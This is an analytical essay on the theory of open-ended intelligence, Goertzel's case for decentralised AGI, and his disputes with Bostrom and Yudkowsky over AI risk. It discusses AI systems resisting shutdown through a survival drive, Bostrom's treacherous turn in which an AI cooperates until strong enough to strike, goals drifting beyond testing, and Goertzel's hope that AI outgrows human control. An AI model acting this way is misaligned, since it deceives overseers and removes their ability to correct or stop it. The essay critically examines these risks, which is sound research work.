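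Goertzel remembers that he and others were already calling for decentralised control of such systems, to keep early AGI away from centralised organisations with narrow goals. He said this in 2023, while leading a blockchain project, and may have overstated how consistent his views had been. Heylighen's 2011 review independently records their contact in 1996 and the 2001 book, so the order of events is still clear. Open-ended intelligence can't be the source of Goertzel's decentralism, but it gave him another reason for it, since he could now argue that decentralised networks would produce a different kind of mind as well as keep power out of a few hands.

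Webmind did not succeed. Goertzel blames the technology of the time, and his next system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, had a more structured design.

### Offer networks and Veitas's thesis

One project, on offer networks, links Goertzel, Heylighen and Veitas directly. An offer network is an economy in which software matches what people offer with what they need, without relying on money. Suppose a pianist will give lessons in return for a bicycle repair, a mechanic will repair bicycles in return for vegetables, and a gardener will give vegetables in return for piano lessons. No two of them can barter, but the three form a loop in which everybody gets what they want. The software writes each offer as a rule, A → B, meaning "if I receive A, I will give B", and searches for chains of rules that form a loop.

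Heylighen, in Brussels, took the idea of offer networks from Goertzel, whom he credits with the "newly proposed concept". He adds features from gift economies, such as a reputation score that rises when people give and falls when they abuse the system. He also wants a surplus of unconditional gifts, because exact loops of exchange are hard to find without money to make up the differences. Veitas gives the same order of events, writing that Goertzel proposed the concept in 2015 and Heylighen explored it further. Goertzel, Goertzel and Goertzel (2017) returned to offer networks in *The global brain and the emerging economy of abundance*, published in the same journal as Heylighen's paper.

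The work then returned to Goertzel's organisation, SingularityNET. Its *Offer Network* (2018) describes its software project as continuing research summarised at a 2015 Brussels workshop, and as close to SingularityNET's aim of a "distributed marketplace of intelligences". Veitas used the project as the test case for his 2019 thesis. Heylighen supervised the thesis, Weinbaum advised on it, Goertzel was one of its examiners and the SingularityNET Foundation partly funded it.

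Veitas wants a way of computing that suits open-ended intelligence. He borrows a distinction from Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 that an intelligent machine needs both discipline and initiative. Its makers can train a disciplined machine and then loosen its constraints, or start with an unorganised machine and develop both qualities together. Veitas thinks nearly all AI has taken the first path, and he chooses the second. In his design, many independent programs exchange messages, and the record of who contacts whom becomes a network that the programs read and alter as they run.

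He illustrates the economic side with a flea market, where buyers often arrive with only a vague idea of what they want and form their preferences as they look around and haggle. Because preferences form there, the flea market is a better example than the market in the 2015 paper. But although the software agents in his offer network may learn what their owner likes, their only goal is to announce preferences and find ways to satisfy them.

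The thesis is most useful on what "decentralised" means. Veitas treats it as a matter of degree that also depends on which connections one looks at. Bitcoin is centralised in its data, since everyone shares one ledger, but decentralised in who controls the computers. A network that starts without a centre may also develop one. No search engine began with a privileged position on the web, yet a few grew into large hubs. Hubs shorten the path between any two points and help a network survive random failures, but they also make it easier to attack deliberately. Veitas warns that they can entrench inequality and reduce diversity.

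### Goertzel's case for decentralised AGI

Goertzel begins his argument in *Open-Ended Motivations* by defining a group of intelligent agents as cooperative if each has a strong implicit goal of staying on the Pareto frontier of all the individuals plus the group as a whole. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off, and the group counts as an extra party with its own interests.

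Suppose two agents can reach only four outcomes, scored by how good each is for the parties (the numbers are not Goertzel's).

| Illustration | First agent | Second agent | Group | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 5 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Hoarding | 9 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Sacrifice | 2 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Stalemate | 4 | 4 | 3 | No |

Stalemate fails the test because sharing is better for everyone. Hoarding passes because any change would leave the first agent worse off, and sacrifice passes because nothing else is as good for the group. The definition therefore allows exploitation, although it excludes waste. Including the group makes this worse, since sacrifice would fail if only the two agents counted. Sacrifice would also fail if the group's score were the sum of its members' scores, but then including the group would add nothing to the test.

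Goertzel acknowledges some of the difficulty. He says a society of fairly separate agents could merge into a "Borg mind", a single collective, in an open-endedly intelligent way. He also lists obstacles to cooperation, such as secrecy, limited resources and the agents' own self-transcendence. Self-transcendence is a serious obstacle because agents that can't foresee what they will become can't tell which outcomes will suit them. Veitas met a similar problem in his simulations. Progress for the network as a whole is hard to define when each agent has its own idea of value and that idea can change.

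Goertzel then applies this to AI, which in his view was used mainly for "selling, killing, spying and gambling" in 2021. He argues that more cooperation between people and machines would make the Global Brain mentally healthier and a good future more likely, and says this was his main motive for creating SingularityNET. He adds that early AGI systems from such networks are more likely to be open-ended than those that companies and governments build for narrower purposes.

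Weinbaum and Veitas's theory gives some support to Goertzel's case for decentralised AGI. It holds that new individuals form where many different agents have to make sense of one another, and an open network probably contains more variety than one company's laboratory. But variety among the builders does not guarantee an open-ended system. Veitas says of his own decentralised architecture that it "does not in any way constrain or guide" the processes that run on it. SingularityNET is a market for AI services, so its developers have to supply what buyers want, which may be quite narrow.

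Goertzel also infers a system's goals too readily from its owner's goals. A company that cares only about profit may still build a wide-ranging system because customers will pay for one. In Goertzel's designs, much of a system's open-endedness comes from its top-level motives and how it reasons about them, and a company could copy both.

He next claims that open-ended systems will have "a significant evolutionary advantage" because the approach to superintelligence will be so uncertain. He doesn't argue for this, and he warns readers that the post doesn't justify many of its conclusions in detail. Adaptable systems do tend to cope better when conditions change, but money, chips and speed matter too, and Goertzel concedes that decentralised projects face a difficult struggle. Webmind had already lost out to a more structured design. Competition inside a network may also reward the free riders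 that worried Heylighen, unless someone has the power to restrain them.

Even if open-ended systems outcompeted others, that would not make them beneficial, because selection favours whatever persists and spreads. Decentralised ownership has the more modest advantage of making it hard for a small group to turn the system against everyone else. Goertzel worried about this danger in the 1990s, and it is a good reason for decentralisation whether or not he is right about open-ended minds.

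Goertzel (2022), in *Open Ended vs Closed Minded Conceptions of Superintelligence*, suggests that Hyperon, SingularityNET and a related project called Hypercycle might lead to beneficial decentralised AGI, and from there to open-ended superintelligence. He considers this more desirable and more realistic than a superintelligence that single-mindedly optimises a fixed goal. But decentralisation may not remain a safeguard once AGI develops into open-ended superintelligence. Spreading control among many people protects them only as long as they can control the system, and ownership matters less as the system forms more goals that nobody can predict.

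## Does the idea answer the arguments for AI risk, and has alignment research used it?

Goertzel hopes for AI systems that outgrow human control, which puts him at odds with two leading writers on AI risk. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. According to Goertzel, nearly all of the book's main ideas had already been put forward by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Goertzel (2015) uses open-ended intelligence to argue against both men in a long review of the book, also titled *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments matter a great deal in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to.

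### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means something like skill at reaching goals. A chemist, for example, can use the same skill to make medicines or poisons, and becoming a better chemist doesn't determine which to make. Bostrom adds "more or less" partly because a very simple mind might be unable to handle a complicated goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. If the thesis is right, a machine could be intelligent enough to be dangerous without being kind.

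The argument for danger rests on a second thesis, instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal is, the system will usually be more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal and gains resources, so systems with very different goals may all compete with people for the same resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued much the same in 2008. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to turn everything in the universe into paperclips. It could kill everyone without malice, because it would use people and their cities as raw material.

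Goertzel divides the case for AI risk into six claims and broadly agrees with the first four: superintelligence is possible, self-improving machines are a likely route to it, people will struggle to predict how such machines will develop, and a machine that starts with human-friendly goals will probably drift away from them as it rewrites itself. He partly accepts the fifth, that its later goals will have little to do with human values. He mainly doubts the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race.

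The disagreement is therefore about what a superintelligence that didn't care about people would do to them. Goertzel replies that nobody can know. He says it might go somewhere that people can't detect, and he points out that humans haven't made ants obsolete. But ants survive because they live in many places where nobody wants to build, and building a road still destroys the colonies under it. Humanity has only one planet, so it is more like a single colony than like ants in general.

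He also thinks that the orthogonality thesis is about which goals could accompany great intelligence in principle, when the important question is which goals will accompany it in the machines that people actually build. Thermodynamics allows, in principle, for a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, but nobody worries about that. People will design, teach and interact with intelligent machines, he argues, so those machines won't be random picks from the space of possible minds.

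He took the same line in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk. Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* dates the episode to 19 May 2026. Goertzel calls the thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but he says its weak form is probably true, meaning that at least one possible mind combines extreme intelligence with terrible values. Shapira agrees that the important question is which minds people will build.

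Goertzel is right that the thesis can't show that disaster is likely. But a mind can be far from random and still be unsafe, because designers choose a training method and then have to find out what goals it produces. Goertzel compares this to raising children, and says his three adult children turned out to be pretty nice people. Shapira points out that it is hard to tell how much of their compassion was innate. Goertzel grants that children's capacity for compassion is innate, and that designers would have to give an AI the equivalent. He thinks this is no harder than other major engineering projects, given enough money and effort, but he hasn't done it yet.

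Goertzel draws a deeper objection from open-ended intelligence. In the 2015 essay he describes a person's goals as ideas that shift constantly and only partly control what the person does. One could probably find a formula that the person's behaviour maximises, but he compares this to the epicycles that Ptolemy's followers used to make the planets fit their theory. Even OpenCog's explicit goals only guide the system, and they may do no more than start its self-organisation. He expects superintelligences to leave optimisation behind altogether.

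Weinbaum goes further in a message the essay quotes, rejecting orthogonality because "competence and goal co-evolve and co-determine each other". Someone learning the piano, for instance, comes to want things they couldn't have wanted before, such as a softer touch in a slow passage. This seems right about how goals often form, but we can't use it to predict which goals will form, since human development has produced poisoners as well as doctors.

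Weinbaum also uses "intelligence" in a different sense from Bostrom. If intelligence includes forming one's own goals, intelligence and goals can't be independent, more or less by definition. Bostrom's thesis is about skill at reaching goals, and a machine could have that skill whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

Weinbaum agrees that building machines to follow rigid goals imposed from outside is very dangerous, and he compares it to slavery. Goertzel similarly concludes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have found a problem with reward-maximising AI and mistaken it for a problem with AI in general. But in *Open-Ended Motivations*, he says that most research on agents that learn from experience designs them to maximise expected reward. If so, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's warning applies to much of the AI that people are building.

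### Would an open-ended intelligence make paperclips?

In 2015 Goertzel argued that a massively superhuman mind was very unlikely to organise itself around "such an extremely stupid goal" as making paperclips. He had made the same argument in 2012 about a machine that maximised Mickey Mouses. Both arguments relied mostly on intuition. *Open-Ended Motivations* adds a reason, arguing that no open-ended intelligence would try to cover the universe with paperclips because doing so would destroy its own individuation, by which Goertzel means its survival as a distinct system, and would do nothing for its self-transcendence. He grants that a paperclip maximiser may be possible, but he would class it as "a rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" rather than a general intelligence.

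Denying that a paperclip maximiser has general intelligence doesn't make it any less dangerous. An atom bomb has no general intelligence either, and it can destroy a city. A paperclip maximiser would be worse, because it could make plans, conceal them and work around anyone who tried to stop it. Bostrom's argument depends only on these abilities. Governments also guard their atom bombs closely, so the comparison supports much tighter control than Goertzel wants.

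The argument also gives less reason to think people would be safe than it seems to. The system would destroy itself only if it turned itself into paperclips too, and humanity would be gone long before it had to make that choice. The conflict with Goertzel's two drives also depends largely on the choice of paperclips, which are a deliberately silly example. Covering the Earth with computers could help a system both survive and grow into something new. An open-ended intelligence could therefore be just as deadly as a paperclip maximiser, even if its goals were far more interesting.

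Goertzel's best reply is G1, the second goal he proposes for such systems, which is to help all systems survive and transcend themselves. A system with this goal would have a reason to leave people alone. But the first goal, the system's own survival and growth, is the only one he says every open-ended intelligence aspires to, so someone has to add G1 as a safeguard.

He also suggests that if the universe tends towards G1, that tendency would act as an immune system against paperclip maximisers. He gives no evidence for such a tendency, and immune systems often fail. One of his own examples of open-ended evolution, in the 2015 essay, is the sudden replacement of the dinosaurs by mammals, in which evolution continued but the dinosaurs died out.

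### A drive to survive

The survival drive that rules out a paperclip maximizer creates another problem, because a system that values its own continued existence has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off or substantially change it. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that machines would come to protect themselves because survival helps with almost any goal. In Goertzel's account, survival is a basic drive from the start.

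In 2015 Goertzel doubted Omohundro's prediction. He compared it to a dog assuming that future super-dogs will mainly want sex, meat and running around. He also argued that self-preservation would be a handicap in a struggle between AIs, because an AI that can build any successor it likes has more designs to choose from than one whose successors must continue its own identity, so it is more likely to produce a winner.

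This covers only the first round of competition, though. If some successors protect themselves and others don't, those that do will tend to survive longer. For much the same reason, natural selection has favored animals that avoid being eaten.

Goertzel's earlier and later positions are also hard to combine. The prospect of losing its individuation would stop a system from making paperclips only if the system cared a lot about preserving itself, and if advanced systems do care that much, Omohundro was right about them. This objection doesn't apply to Weinbaum and Veitas, because their theory has no built-in preference for keeping anything intact, but for the same reason it can't support Goertzel's argument about paperclips.

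Goertzel could answer that self-transcendence weakens the drive for self-preservation. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, he says that a system which wants to transform itself radically may have to sacrifice its continuity. He also distinguishes healthy individuation from attachment, in which a system keeps repeating some small pattern even when this gets in the way of larger and more interesting ones. He attributes attachment partly to learning through punishment, because a system that can lose the rewards it has gained learns to guard them. Learning only from positive rewards gives it less reason to do so.

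This might make an AI less defensive, but it would still lose all its future rewards if it were switched off. And a system willing to give up its identity to grow may be unwilling to do so because a person asks.

### Goals that nobody can check in advance

Self-transcendence makes testing difficult because Goertzel accepts that nobody can generally foresee the goals it will lead to. Developers can test the goals a system has now, but the results may not apply to what it becomes. Bostrom describes a related danger, the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike. An open-ended system could produce the same outcome without deceit if it had good goals during testing and acquired different ones later.

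Goertzel gives his main reply in his 2024 paper on metagoals. He regards strict control as unrealistic, so he wants developers to guide how a system's goals change. He admits that the problem has no full solution that is both general and realistic. His approach is unlikely to provide absolute guarantees, but he thinks it could strongly bias a system towards its makers' broad guidelines.

Goertzel hopes to guide such systems towards reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for a state in which a person's general principles and particular judgements support each other. He adds that AIs that moved towards this state in close collaboration with diverse human communities would come fairly close to "coherent extrapolated volition". This is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on the values people would converge on if they knew more, reasoned better and talked things through.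 So the two opponents want something quite similar here, though Goertzel concedes that neither concept is very precise.

If strict control of such systems is impossible, guiding them is clearly better than nothing, but there is also good reason to be alarmed about building them. Goertzel also suggests that a system might sometimes let its goals change faster than usual, for example to survive or grow. That would weaken the guidance in some of the cases where people would most want it to hold.

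Goertzel told Shapira that his mathematics works for a superintelligence, which could simulate the effects of a change to its own code before making it and reject any change that would spoil its goals. For this sort of reason, he has convinced himself that a beneficial superintelligence would probably stay beneficial. He hasn't been able to show the same for a system that has only just reached human level, since it can't model itself nearly as well. He also hasn't found a convincing argument that an AGI that starts out nasty will become kind.

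Yet his reassurance is weakest for the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, which he thinks is the most dangerous time, partly because people will be trying to use these systems against each other. He expects AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months of reaching human level, and far more so within another year or two.

For now his team relies on trial and error. Its OmegaClaw agents sometimes misread what a user wants, or disable themselves by rewriting their own code, so they now test changes on a clone first. This should catch a change that breaks the agent immediately, but it could easily miss one that shifts its goals over several months.

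Shapira returned to the subject three days after the episode came out, in a livestream titled *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. He agrees with Goertzel that an AI's goals will tend to become stable eventually. But he expects the stable goals to be ones that people don't share, because nobody has the tools to make an AI settle on the right ones. He also doubts that developers will always be able to stop a system and fix it. Today's coding agents obey a stop command, but he thinks people are wrong to assume that later systems will.

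### What Goertzel thinks people should do

Bostrom suggested that an international project might develop superintelligence under very tight control, perhaps with its scientists physically isolated. In principle, it might employ only one scientist. Goertzel considers this plan unrealistic and dangerous. He quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who calls it "the highway to tyranny" because whoever has guns and money would control the few people chosen for it. Goertzel prefers open-source development because it can draw on the insight of far more people. He admits that terrorists or dictators could copy the code, but expects them to progress more slowly than everyone else.

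He also favours the "proactionary principle" of Max More, a founding philosopher of transhumanism, under which people should weigh the opportunities lost through restrictions as well as the risks of going ahead. Goertzel jokes that a caveman could have opposed farming because it might kill everybody. The comparison is weak because farming began in scattered places, so a disaster in one would have left people alive elsewhere, whereas Bostrom is worried about a mistake that leaves no one to learn from it.

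Goertzel argues more convincingly that delay is risky too, because advancing technology lets smaller groups do more damage and AGI might help to stop them. He proposes an "AGI Nanny", a temporary system that would protect humanity from dangerous technologies while more advanced AGI emerged at a measured pace. But the Nanny would be useful only as long as it kept its protective goals, and Goertzel doubts that anyone can guarantee this in a system that modifies itself.

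Open-ended intelligence doesn't settle the policy question. It implies that the future is hard to predict, and Goertzel infers that nobody is entitled to call disaster highly probable, but the same reasoning rules out calling it highly improbable. He says he can't prove his intuition that pursuing AGI now will do more good than harm. When Shapira asked him for his probability of doom, he answered "π percent", because he sees no rational way to estimate it. He would still speed up AI research if he could, partly because he believes his own group would get to AGI first.

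### Who has taken up the idea?

Goertzel's own work on metagoals is the most direct application of open-ended intelligence to an alignment problem. He told Shapira that MIRI's researchers had run into the same difficulty as he had, since their theory also worked best for systems with almost unlimited computing power. This similarity does not show that MIRI used Weinbaum and Veitas's theory.

The theory came up in the debate when Shapira read out a passage in which Goertzel describes open-ended intelligences as seeking "both survival and self-transcendence", and asked whether the second drive makes it safer to rush ahead. Goertzel credited Weaver's doctoral thesis and called this a weird question, since he thinks all complex self-organising systems have that drive. He said that on the whole it does make things safer, because the alternative is to give a very powerful system the 2026 values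 of one part of society and never let them change.

In the later livestream, Shapira said he didn't see transcendence as a universal drive. His doubt is reasonable, because horseshoe crabs are complex, self-organising and alive, yet they have kept much the same form for well over a hundred million years.

Other researchers use the phrase "open-ended intelligence" without any apparent connection to Weinbaum and Veitas. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) develop their own definition from Kant and the logician Kurt Gödel, and their reference list includes no work by Weinbaum, Veitas or Goertzel. They argue that a system with a fixed purpose treats only some signals as meaningful, so its performance eventually stops improving however much computing power it has. For example, a program that examines X-rays only for broken bones will never learn to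 find tumours. To improve further, the system needs a new purpose, so an open-ended intelligence must be able to change its own goals.

Weinbaum and Veitas would probably agree, but Hegelich and colleagues differ from them in allowing that intelligent systems may begin with quite different ultimate purposes, such as preserving life or maximising knowledge. This is closer to Bostrom's view than to Weinbaum's. Hegelich and colleagues also consider it a failure, not a desirable form of alignment, when a whole population's values converge, because its members may then stop producing new aims. An alignment researcher could answer that some values, such as not killing people, are worth converging on.

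Machine-learning researchers also use the term "open-endedness", usually to mean a system's ability to keep producing new and learnable tasks or behaviours. A system can do this with a training objective that never changes, so the term's popularity is not evidence that Weinbaum and Veitas's theory has spread.

One debate and one reference list can't show how many alignment researchers have read or cited Weinbaum and Veitas. The theory might not appeal to them for reasons other than Shapira's doubt about the universal drive. It relies heavily on emergence, and according to Goertzel, Yudkowsky thinks people use words like "emergence" to avoid admitting that they don't yet understand something. Goertzel also acknowledges that many scientists mock continental philosophy, the tradition Deleuze belongs to, and that its writing is opaque.

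Other explanations are conjecture. Personal history may have contributed, since the organisation that became MIRI sponsored some of Goertzel's early work, and Yudkowsky once gave a talk at Webmind telling its staff to stop what they were doing. A more likely reason is that the theory gives researchers little to test, because its measure of intelligence depends on a function that nobody has defined. Alignment researchers also want to know in advance what a system will do, so even if they accepted that advanced AI will be open-ended, they might think this describes their problem without helping to solve it.
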